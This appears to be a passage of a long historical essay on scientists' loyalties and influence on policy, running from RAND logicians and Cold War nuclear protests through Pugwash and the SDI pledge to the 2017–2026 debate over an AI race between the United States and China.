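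American philosophers served their government less publicly than Bergson or Troeltsch had in 1914. RAND employed the logician Olaf Helmer from its early days and hired Alfred Tarski and W. V. Quine, two of the century's most important logicians, as consultants. In 1948 RAND published Tarski's proof that a mechanical procedure can decide any question in elementary algebra and geometry. Around the same time, Helmer asked a young economist, Kenneth Arrow, how RAND's game theorists could treat the United States and the Soviet Union as single players with preferences when each country consists of many people who want different things. Arrow tried to find a way to combine those people's preferences and proved that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, a result that later contributed to his Nobel Prize.

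In work closer to war, Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts in the early 1950s to imagine themselves as Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. The experts answered separately, were told some of the reasoning behind the others' answers, and then estimated again. The highest estimate was at first a hundred times the lowest, but by the fifth round it was only about twice the lowest. The procedure, known as the Delphi method, is still in use, although experts can converge on a wrong answer.

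These logicians had to pass a security check, but none had to declare that America was in the right. In 1951 RAND dismissed J. C. C. McKinsey, who had prepared Tarski's proof for publication, because the government considered homosexuals vulnerable to blackmail. McKinsey pointed out that nobody could blackmail him because he was open about his homosexuality.

University philosophers also faced political tests. In January 1949 the University of Washington dismissed Herbert Phillips, an assistant professor of philosophy, for belonging to the Communist Party. Sidney Hook, a former student of Dewey's, defended such dismissals, arguing that party members could not inquire freely because they had agreed to follow the party line. His argument justified looking closely at how a particular teacher taught, but universities often treated membership alone as proof that a teacher could not inquire freely.

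Two scholars have argued that this pressure changed philosophy. George Reisch's *How the Cold War Transformed Philosophy of Science* (2005) follows the logical empiricists, a group of mostly Central European philosophers who wanted philosophy to be as clear and testable as science. In the 1930s several of them, above all Otto Neurath, had linked this programme to socialism and public education. By the late 1950s their American successors were writing mainly technical papers about confirmation and explanation. Reisch found that the FBI had investigated Philipp Frank and Rudolf Carnap, and that Hook had pressed Carnap to withdraw his support from a peace conference that Hook considered a Communist front. John McCumber argued more broadly in *Time in the Ditch* (2001) that American philosophers came to define their work as a search for timeless truths partly because that was politically safe,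 and that this helped analytic philosophy, which emphasizes logic and the close study of language, to push out its rivals.

Such claims are hard to prove because people who avoid a subject out of fear seldom say so in writing. The British case counts against the broader claim, since analytic philosophy dominated Oxford and Cambridge in the same years without a purge on the American scale. The movement's political wing had also lost its best organiser when Neurath died in 1945.

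Krist Vaesen and Joel Katzav offered a different explanation in 2019. They found that logical empiricists who advised the National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds research, had steered its grants towards philosophy of science that left out moral and political values, and had gone further than its administrators required. In their view, the political climate was at most an indirect cause. This explains which philosophers got grants more convincingly than it explains what the others dared to say in public. Neither explanation fits Carnap well, since he went on supporting left-wing causes while the FBI kept a file on him, and his published philosophy was about as technical as it had been in Vienna.

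## What weakened national loyalties among Cold War scientists, and did it change policy?

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, or radioactive dust. The whole crew became ill, and one man died. Physicists had worried about nuclear war since 1945, but fallout gave them a new argument. Dust from a large enough attack would drift back over the attacker, so even a scientist who was sure his side was right could doubt that it would gain anything from a war. Few of the scientists who opposed nuclear policy over the next thirty years stopped preferring their own country, and most argued that its weapons no longer made it safer.

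### Public statements

Bertrand Russell put this argument to British radio listeners on 23 December 1954, in a talk that led to a joint statement by scientists, as McMaster University recounts in *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. Einstein signed the statement days before he died, and Russell released it in July 1955. In the statement, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), they asked readers to think of themselves as members of a biological species. They saw no point in looking for steps that would give one side victory, because "there no longer are such steps". But they acknowledged that most signers were "not neutral in feeling".

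The eleven signers of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto had evidently read it, unlike many of the Ninety-Three in 1914. Joliot, by then a prominent Communist, wanted it to say that mankind should renounce war "as a means of settling differences between States", which left room for revolutions. The American geneticist Hermann Muller wanted disarmament to mean a balanced reduction of all weapons. Russell printed their reservations as footnotes. The signers were also careful to say that experts thought human extinction possible but not certain. They asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes. No government changed its policy as a result, but scientists did meet two years later, as the signers had asked.

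Eighteen West German physicists made a narrower demand in April 1957. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had just told reporters that tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons were only a further development of artillery, and that the new West German army must have them. The British had held six of the eighteen at Farm Hall, including Hahn, Heisenberg and Weizsäcker. In their declaration, translated on the University of Göttingen's page *The Manifesto*, the physicists pointed out that one such weapon could do about as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They thought a small country would be safest if it gave up nuclear weapons of every kind, and said none of them would help to make, test or use any.

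They had first tried to persuade the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, in private. They wrote to him in November 1956, and in January he met them, berated them and threatened them with the law on treason. They were hardly disloyal, since in the declaration they sided with the West against Communism and accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was, for the time being, helping to keep the peace. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, finds that they were motivated by the interests of their science as well as by moral responsibility. They wanted to build reactors, and publicly promising not to build bombs could help them do so.

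Adenauer replied that advice to give up nuclear weapons had nothing to do with science. But he faced an election in September, and on 17 April he met five of the physicists and agreed on a joint statement. The government repeated that it would not produce nuclear weapons, and so had no reason to ask physicists for help. This was less of a concession than it looked, because West Germany had already renounced production in 1954 as a condition of joining NATO (Schrafstetter 2004, *The Long Shadow of the Past*). Adenauer's party won an absolute majority that September. In March 1958 parliament agreed to supply the army with nuclear missiles whose warheads stayed in American custody.

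The physicists therefore failed to stop the policy that had provoked them. They may have made a purely German bomb less likely, since any government that wanted one would have needed them or their students, but West Germany's allies did not want a German bomb either.

In 1957 the American chemist and Nobel laureate Linus Pauling appealed to American scientists to support an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. According to the National Library of Medicine, he received more than 2,000 positive replies within ten days. President Eisenhower complained of scientists who seemed "out of their own field of competence", much as Adenauer had. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition with 9,235 signatures from around the world. *Linus Carl Pauling* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1960) gives a total of 11,021, probably because more people signed later.

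Some of the criticism that followed was fair. About two-fifths of the 9,235 signers came from socialist countries, where scientists had little freedom to sign or to refuse. *Time* objected that the petition did not mention inspections, without which neither side could be sure the other had stopped testing. Senators went much further. According to the news report *Anti-Test Campaign*, a subcommittee told Pauling to name the people who had helped him, and he refused because he expected reprisals against them. In March 1961, the subcommittee accused him of favouring the Soviet Union, the Press reported in *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961).

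In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The National Library of Medicine attributes the treaty to growing public pressure. The Cuban missile crisis the previous October had also frightened the American and Soviet leaders into wanting an agreement. Time's objection helps to explain why the treaty still allowed underground tests. Governments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but an underground one looked much like an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. They carried out more than half of all their tests after signing. The treaty gave Pauling's signers what they wanted on fallout but did very little to limit the arms race.

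Andrei Sakharov's doubts also began with fallout. In 1958, while still designing Soviet weapons, he estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people. When he urged Khrushchev in 1961 not to resume testing, Khrushchev told him in front of colleagues to leave politics to the politicians. By his account, experiences like this made him lose his trust in the leadership. In a private letter in 1967, he urged the Communist Party leaders to accept an American proposal to limit missile defences, and they would not let him discuss the subject in print.

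The following year he wrote a long essay, *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*, which readers in Moscow copied by typewriter and The New York Times published in July 1968. He argued that mankind could not survive if it stayed divided, that the socialist and capitalist systems should grow more alike, and that neither could solve its problems without free discussion. He asked for far more than Pauling had, and the Soviet government granted none of it. Officials barred him from secret work, so he lost the access that had let him advise ministers, and in 1980 they exiled him to the city of Gorky.

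### The Pugwash meetings

The scientists' meeting that Russell and Einstein had asked for took place in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, on the estate of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. Thinkers Lodge's *Statement of International Meeting* (1957) records participants from ten nations. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, became the main organiser of the later conferences. Scientists came as individuals, spoke in private and mostly avoided publicity. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to talk about weapons policy. They got to know one another at the conferences, and some of the most useful conversations then took place elsewhere, in small groups.

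Missile defence is the best-documented case. At first, many Soviet scientists saw nothing wrong with a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles. American scientists gave two reasons for limiting such weapons. First, if one side built missile defences, the other could cheaply add enough warheads to overwhelm them, so both sides would end up with more warheads. Second, the defences would work better against the few missiles that survived a surprise attack than against a full attack, which would tempt each side to strike first in a crisis. This is another example of the security dilemma, and an unusually clear one, because the step that threatens the other side is purely defensive.

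Two Americans, the engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, presented this case at a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, was sceptical but came to sympathise after further informal meetings that year. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel credits him and the physicist Lev Artsimovich with later helping to persuade their government. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited each to two missile-defence sites.

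Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the treaty to a group of American experts whose ideas the US government adopted before they spread to the Soviet Union. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, gives more weight to the Soviet scientists, who had enough prestige to reach their country's leaders. The two accounts are compatible, and neither requires anyone to have given up a national loyalty, since the Americans argued that limits would make both countries safer.

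The argument is weakest at its last step, the claim that Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders. There is very little direct evidence of what the scientists told Leonid Brezhnev or his colleagues, who could have heard the same argument from American officials. In June 1967, more than three years after the meeting in India, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected that argument when the American defence secretary made it to him in person. By 1972 Soviet leaders also badly wanted an agreement with Washington, and they may have decided that their defences would not work anyway, in which case they gave up little by signing.

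Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including this treaty and the test ban, in a September 1972 report quoted in Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023). But he was writing to persuade his government to keep supporting the Soviet group, so he had a strong reason to overstate Pugwash's influence. Pugwash probably made the Soviet decision on missile defence easier, but it is unlikely that anyone can now prove the decision depended on it.

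The evidence on the test ban is weaker. At a conference in 1962, scientists proposed placing sealed automatic earthquake detectors on each country's territory to reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The scientists helped to keep the negotiations going, but the governments still disagreed about inspections, and the treaty they signed the next summer did not need the detectors because it left out underground tests.

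Critics in the United States called Pugwash a Communist front, and they were right that the Soviet delegates were not free. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) discusses recent research on how governments managed their scientists. Soviet officials decided who attended from the Eastern bloc and which topics were suitable. The Chinese Communist Party chose its delegates mainly for political reliability and told them what line to take. In 1969 Czechoslovak scientists begged the organisers not to put the Soviet invasion of their country on the agenda. The organisers refused, and the Czechoslovaks stopped taking part.

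One of the reviewers, John Krige, answers that Western delegates were not independent either. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, needed no instructions because he could be relied on to give official Washington's views. Adenauer trusted Weizsäcker to represent West German interests. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade some of its advisers to meet Soviet scientists separately. Krige's comparison goes a little too far, since an American who departed from the official line risked much less than a Russian did. But he is right that Pugwash mattered because of these connections, as a Soviet physicist whom the leadership distrusted could have agreed with Ruina completely without changing anything.

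The same connections narrowed what the meetings could discuss. Japanese members wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and some thought colleagues who accepted deterrence had betrayed the 1955 manifesto. A contributor to Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash* similarly complains that arms control made nuclear weapons more acceptable.

### Refusing the work

By the late 1960s the Vietnam War had given many American scientists a different reason to distrust their government. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was one of the largest military contractors among American universities. On 4 March 1969 scientists and students there stopped research for a day and held public discussions, though many laboratories carried on as usual. The faculty organisers, who founded the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked colleagues to turn from military technology to environmental and social problems.

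After more protests that autumn, MIT decided to give up its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles. The laboratory became independent in 1973 and kept designing the guidance systems, so the protests changed MIT's connection with the work but didn't reduce the amount of it.

A much larger refusal followed in 1985. Two years earlier, President Reagan had called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and his government set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, to develop defences against missiles. In the spring of 1985, an SDI office began recruiting university researchers. It received about 3,000 inquiries, and officials called the response "immediate and overwhelming".

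Physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois answered with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In the text, which the American Physical Society (APS) reproduces, they explained that they thought the programme was using the names of well-known universities to win money from Congress. They were trying more to deny the programme respectability than to deprive it of labour. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that by 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments.

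These numbers do not show how much research the pledge prevented, because a physicist who worked on lasers might have given up a lot by refusing missile defence money, while one who studied galaxies gave up nothing. The 3,000 inquiries are also hard to interpret, because asking about a grant did not commit anyone to taking it. Simon Worden, an SDI official, pointed out that very little of the programme was basic research, which is mostly what universities do. Companies and weapons laboratories did the rest, and the programme needed only a small share of the country's physicists to accept its money.

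Supporters of the programme organised too. About 90 scientists, half of them physicists, joined a committee with the physicist Frederick Seitz as acting chairman. They argued that it was unscientific to reject missile defence so early in the research. Their group was new and the pledge was almost a year old, so the difference in numbers exaggerates the difference in support. The Union of Concerned Scientists paid for a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen APS members, which is a better guide. Respondents thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 per cent. Most physicists therefore agreed with the pledge's organisers about the programme but approved of basic research that signers were refusing to do.

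Scientists at industrial and government laboratories chose a milder protest. In an open letter, Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) asked Congress to keep SDI at the scale of exploratory research, but they did not ask anyone to refuse the work. Laboratory staff had little control over their funding sources, and for some, a pledge to refuse SDI work would have amounted to a promise to resign.

Jack Ruina, who had argued against missile defences in 1964, also disliked SDI, but he opposed the pledge. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that researchers depend on their colleagues' judgement of their work, and that this judgement suffers when colleagues also decide which causes are just. The objection is serious, especially for a graduate student in one of the 59 departments where most people had signed. It is weaker against a professor who signs for himself and leaves others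 alone, though the pledge did invite others to join.

Pressure also came from the Pentagon. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* quotes Donald Hicks, a senior official there, telling senators that he did not want to fund people who were "outspoken" against the department's aims, even for basic research. Unlike the signers, Hicks controlled funding, so his remark threatened academic freedom at least as much as they did.

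### What happened to missile defence

SDI never produced a shield. Congress usually gave it less than Reagan asked for, but still several billion dollars a year. An APS study group reported in 1987 that it would take at least a decade of research to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could provide such a shield. Then the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the programme and turned it towards defence against smaller attacks. By then it had cost about $30 billion.

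Technical failure and the end of the Cold War explain most of this, and both would have happened without a pledge. The signers mainly wanted to make it harder for officials to claim that scientists supported the programme, and they probably succeeded. This may have helped sceptics in Congress trim the budget. Nobody has shown that a project stopped because researchers refused to work on it.

Scientists may have had more influence on how Moscow reacted. Soviet leaders had refused to cut missiles unless the United States gave up SDI. Evangelista quotes Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, telling his hosts in Moscow in April 1985 that once both sides were cutting missiles, "there would be no political support for Star Wars". Sakharov, whom Mikhail Gorbachev had released from exile in December 1986, said much the same at a Moscow conference in February 1987, and argued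 that the Soviet Union could overcome any shield cheaply. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped the condition for medium-range missiles, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate them. Gorbachev also had other advisers who agreed and a weak economy to worry about, so the timing at most suggests that the scientists influenced him.

In 1963, 1972 and 1987, governments accepted limits that were exactly defined and did not require either country to trust the other's intentions. Their leaders already had some reason to want an agreement. Scientists could give them reasons to accept a particular limit, and argued that it would make their own country safer. Russell and Einstein's appeal to abolish war and Sakharov's hopes for a more united world were too general to sign as a treaty.

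Protest and private advice also worked better together than either did alone. In 1969 American scientists campaigned alongside residents who did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and that August the Senate split evenly over whether to build a missile-defence system. The split made a treaty more attractive to the White House. Evangelista finds that popular activism favoured restraint mainly in the United States, while in the Soviet Union respect for scientists gave them access to the leadership.

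The effect of refusal depended on how easily the government could replace the scientists who refused. The Göttingen eighteen included many of the people who could have led a West German bomb project, so their promise not to work on one mattered even to a chancellor who thought they should stay out of politics. SDI could proceed without the 3,700 professors who refused its money, as long as a few hundred others would take the contracts.

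## How did the idea of an AI race with China spread, and how far is it true?

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no comparable technological rival until China began to catch up. In July 2017 China's State Council published a New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed at once. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, and nobody has shown that the Chinese project existed.

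The fear of losing to China became official in 2021, when the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report. The commission warned that without action the United States would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China" within a decade, as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. It asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

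OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and officials began to worry more about AGI. Three ideas became popular in Washington: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Two 2024 essays drew policy conclusions from these ideas. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an "entente strategy", in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly while denying their rivals the chips to do the same. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a militarily superior alliance. In "Situational Awareness", the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion dollars' worth of power plants and computing.

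Aschenbrenner also thought that racing could make AI safer. If American developers had a healthy lead, he argued, they could give up part of it to work on safety, and the government could negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan would work only if China stood by while the United States gained a decisive advantage, and if the American government cared enough about safety to give up some of the lead for it. They see little sign of such concern under President Trump.

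Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. In a March 2025 submission to his administration, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". That July, the White House declared at the start of its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance".

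### Two meanings of winning

Trump's officials still described AI as a race with China, but many of them changed what counted as winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of the administration's AI policy, said that winning meant the world running on American chips, software and models instead of Chinese ones.

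The two meanings call for opposite policies on chips. If the first country to build AGI wins everything, selling advanced chips to China helps a rival get there. If the country with the most users wins, refusing to sell leaves a market to Chinese chipmakers. The American government has not decided between these views, and its policy has followed both. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began to consider them case by case. In June it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models, which stopped even British customers from using them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

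China competes more openly for users than for AGI. Its leading companies publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" and launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that in the same month the US secretary of state told American diplomats to promote American AI and to describe other countries' efforts to build their own from scratch as a waste of money. oiip's *The Great AI Game* argues that having the best model matters mainly to the two superpowers, because open models give everyone else something nearly as good within months. A Chinese model half a year behind the best American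 one could therefore still win users in much of the world.

This second contest is ordinary trade rivalry. A country that loses customers can win them back, so it has far less reason to skip safety tests than a country that expects to lose everything by coming second. The Action Plan blurs the two kinds of contest when it says that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will gain economic and military benefits, which describes a market, but also compares the contest to the space race, which had a single winner.

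### What the promoters stood to gain

In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim completed *When the chips are down*, a paper on how technology companies and investors spread the race narrative. Liu set out much of its argument in the Transformer article. She writes that the influential voices under Biden included Schmidt, Anthropic, and the research organisations RAND and CSET, both of which received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Under Trump, by her account, they came from the circle around the investor Peter Thiel and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

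Many of these people had money at stake. The software company Palantir and the data company Scale AI both warned about China while winning Pentagon contracts, worth up to $10 billion in Palantir's case. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission, to support requests ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules. Nvidia cited the rivalry in arguing against export controls, which cost it sales. Anthropic cited it in arguing for the controls, which also hold back some of its competitors.

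The critics disclose their own connection to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and it also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Liu names both the first group and its funder, even though these ties might have tempted the critics to treat the group leniently.

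The fact that someone benefits from a claim is a reason to check it, but does not settle whether it is true. The air force gained from the belief in a missile gap, and the refugee physicists had nothing to gain from believing in a German bomb, but both groups were wrong.

### What the Chinese government and companies want

China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state programme to build AGI would need to.

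A country's public plans are weak evidence about its secret ones. Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working secretly on fission when well-known physicists stopped publishing in the journals. Chinese laboratories, by contrast, have publicly released some of their best AI models. Rendall and colleagues likewise see none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. A state might let its companies publish to hide a larger project, but the companies would be giving away much of what that project needed.

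Chinese company heads have been more ambitious than their government. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. The title of an article by Ó hÉigeartaigh, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, continues "but U.S. companies are". This compares the Chinese government with American companies, although companies make most of the breakthroughs in both countries. If American companies are racing because their leaders want AGI, then several Chinese companies are racing too, though with fewer resources.

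The difference in resources between American and Chinese AI companies is large. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. China's Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in all, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Private figures leave out what the Chinese state spends, so they exaggerate the difference somewhat. DeepSeek's chief executive says that money was never the obstacle. IT Brief UK quotes him as complaining that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", which suggests that he wants to catch up.

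### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates from 2026 range from about 3 per cent to about eight months, and these do not measure the same thing. The Stanford index puts the gap in March at 2.7 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 rating points on Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. As in chess, only the difference between two ratings means anything, so dividing it by the leader's total makes any gap look tiny. The usual formula converts ratings into preferences:

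chance that a user prefers the leader = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

For 39 points this comes to about 56 per cent. The lead is small, but no smaller than the one in the previous year's index, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* rounds to 2 per cent.

Other measures show Chinese models catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap with US models averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the year before May 2026, then fell to 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

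The gap has been wider and steadier when measured in time. Epoch AI, a research group, found that American companies had made every leading model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying. The percentage gap can shrink while the lag in months stays the same, because good models all score near the top of a test once it has become easy for them.

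How large the American lead looks depends on the test. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models at designing web pages and other user interfaces. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly below the most recent leading models on hacking tasks. The American lead may also be larger than these comparisons suggest, because they cover only released models. In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

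In an interview for *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), the China specialist Samm Sacks calls the gap "narrow and fragile". "Narrow" is fair, but "fragile" is harder to judge because a lag of only months has lasted for more than three years. However, China has more laboratories near the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against dozens of strong Chinese developers, so the failure of any one Chinese company would not end the competition.

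### Military use

Both governments want AI for their armed forces. China's 2017 plan called for closer links between civilian and military research, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of systems, arguing that "speed wins". He said moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

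It is much harder to establish what Chinese forces can do with AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, but he was trying to sell AI to the Pentagon. The war in Ukraine offers better evidence about how long a military lead lasts. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission, so neither has kept that advantage to itself.

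### Must America keep going because China will?

On 8 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued against slowing AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he said "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes his warning that in that case "there is no day after tomorrow".

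Bessent had good evidence that China was competing hard. In June Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a world ranking for coding tasks that models carry out largely on their own, and Kimi K3 followed a month later. Hajdari saw no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies do not go to such trouble unless they badly want to catch up. In April, intelligence agencies of the United States and four allies had warned that AI able to cripple governments was months away. A country that might face such attacks has good reason to want defences at least as capable.

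We can't infer from this what China would do if both countries slowed down together. Bessent considered only a pause by America alone, and the British officers who wrote about Persian railways in 1903 made the same omission. Eight days after his remarks, Bessent told *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. The talks therefore show that China will cooperate on some precautions, but not that it would agree to a pause.

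Anthropic has argued both for international restraint and for denying China chips. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) calls this incoherent, because restraint would need China's cooperation. The two positions are compatible if chip controls give the United States time and it uses that time to negotiate. But a country under pressure may wait to negotiate until it has its own chips, in which case the controls will have made agreement harder.

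How far a country can hold back depends partly on the size of its lead. York thought the United States could have held back on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 because it had a large margin in other weapons. A lead of seven or eight months leaves much less room, but a pause of a few weeks would use up only a small part of that lead.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a lead is worth little because knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. Competitors still learned that the approach succeeded, and four months later DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. The Soviet Union had similarly learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. Arbel and Tokson conclude that going faster often speeds up competitors too. Anthropic's complaint about distillation supports this conclusion, because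 if Chinese companies learn partly by copying American models, an American pause would leave them with less to copy.

Some leads do last, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson mention both, which depend on factories and practical skill that can't be downloaded. The computing power behind the largest AI models is partly this kind of advantage. Companies can also prevent competitors from distilling their best models by keeping those models to themselves, as OpenAI has done with the one that produced the mathematical proof.

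Arbel and Tokson also point out that an AI race has no finish line. Each side can keep improving its systems, and in their view a country could win permanently only by conquering or disabling the other. The most serious objection is that AI may soon improve itself, so a small lead would grow instead of fading. They doubt this, because returns usually diminish and chips and electricity would still limit progress. Since they wrote in May 2026, however, OpenAI has announced that it has built an "automated research intern". If such systems greatly speed up research, the first company to have them might pull away for a time, though a competitor that reached the same stage a few months later would speed up too.

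### Does the belief produce the race?

Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. American officials restrict China's access to chips because they think China is racing. Chinese leaders see the restrictions as hostile and put more effort into AI, and the Americans take this as confirmation. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar "snowball effect", in which a cornered China might look for leverage elsewhere, including around Taiwan.

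There is some evidence for the early steps. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the chip controls raised Chinese costs while Chinese developers learned to do more with less computing power. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, and a Chinese participant there complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. But this is one anecdote, and China announced its goal of AI leadership in 2017, five years before the controls. The self-fulfilling part of the argument is still mostly a forecast, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge in writing that China may yet feel compelled to race. Beria's reaction to Truman's announcement in 1950 is a reason to take that forecast seriously.

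Leading Chinese scientists disagree with one another, and with Silicon Valley, about what AGI would require. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will produce it. He thinks it will need a body that can act in the physical world, and so does Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. If they are right, China and the United States are not pursuing the same technology by the same method. Zhu's institute is committed to a rival approach, though, so he has an interest in doubting language models.

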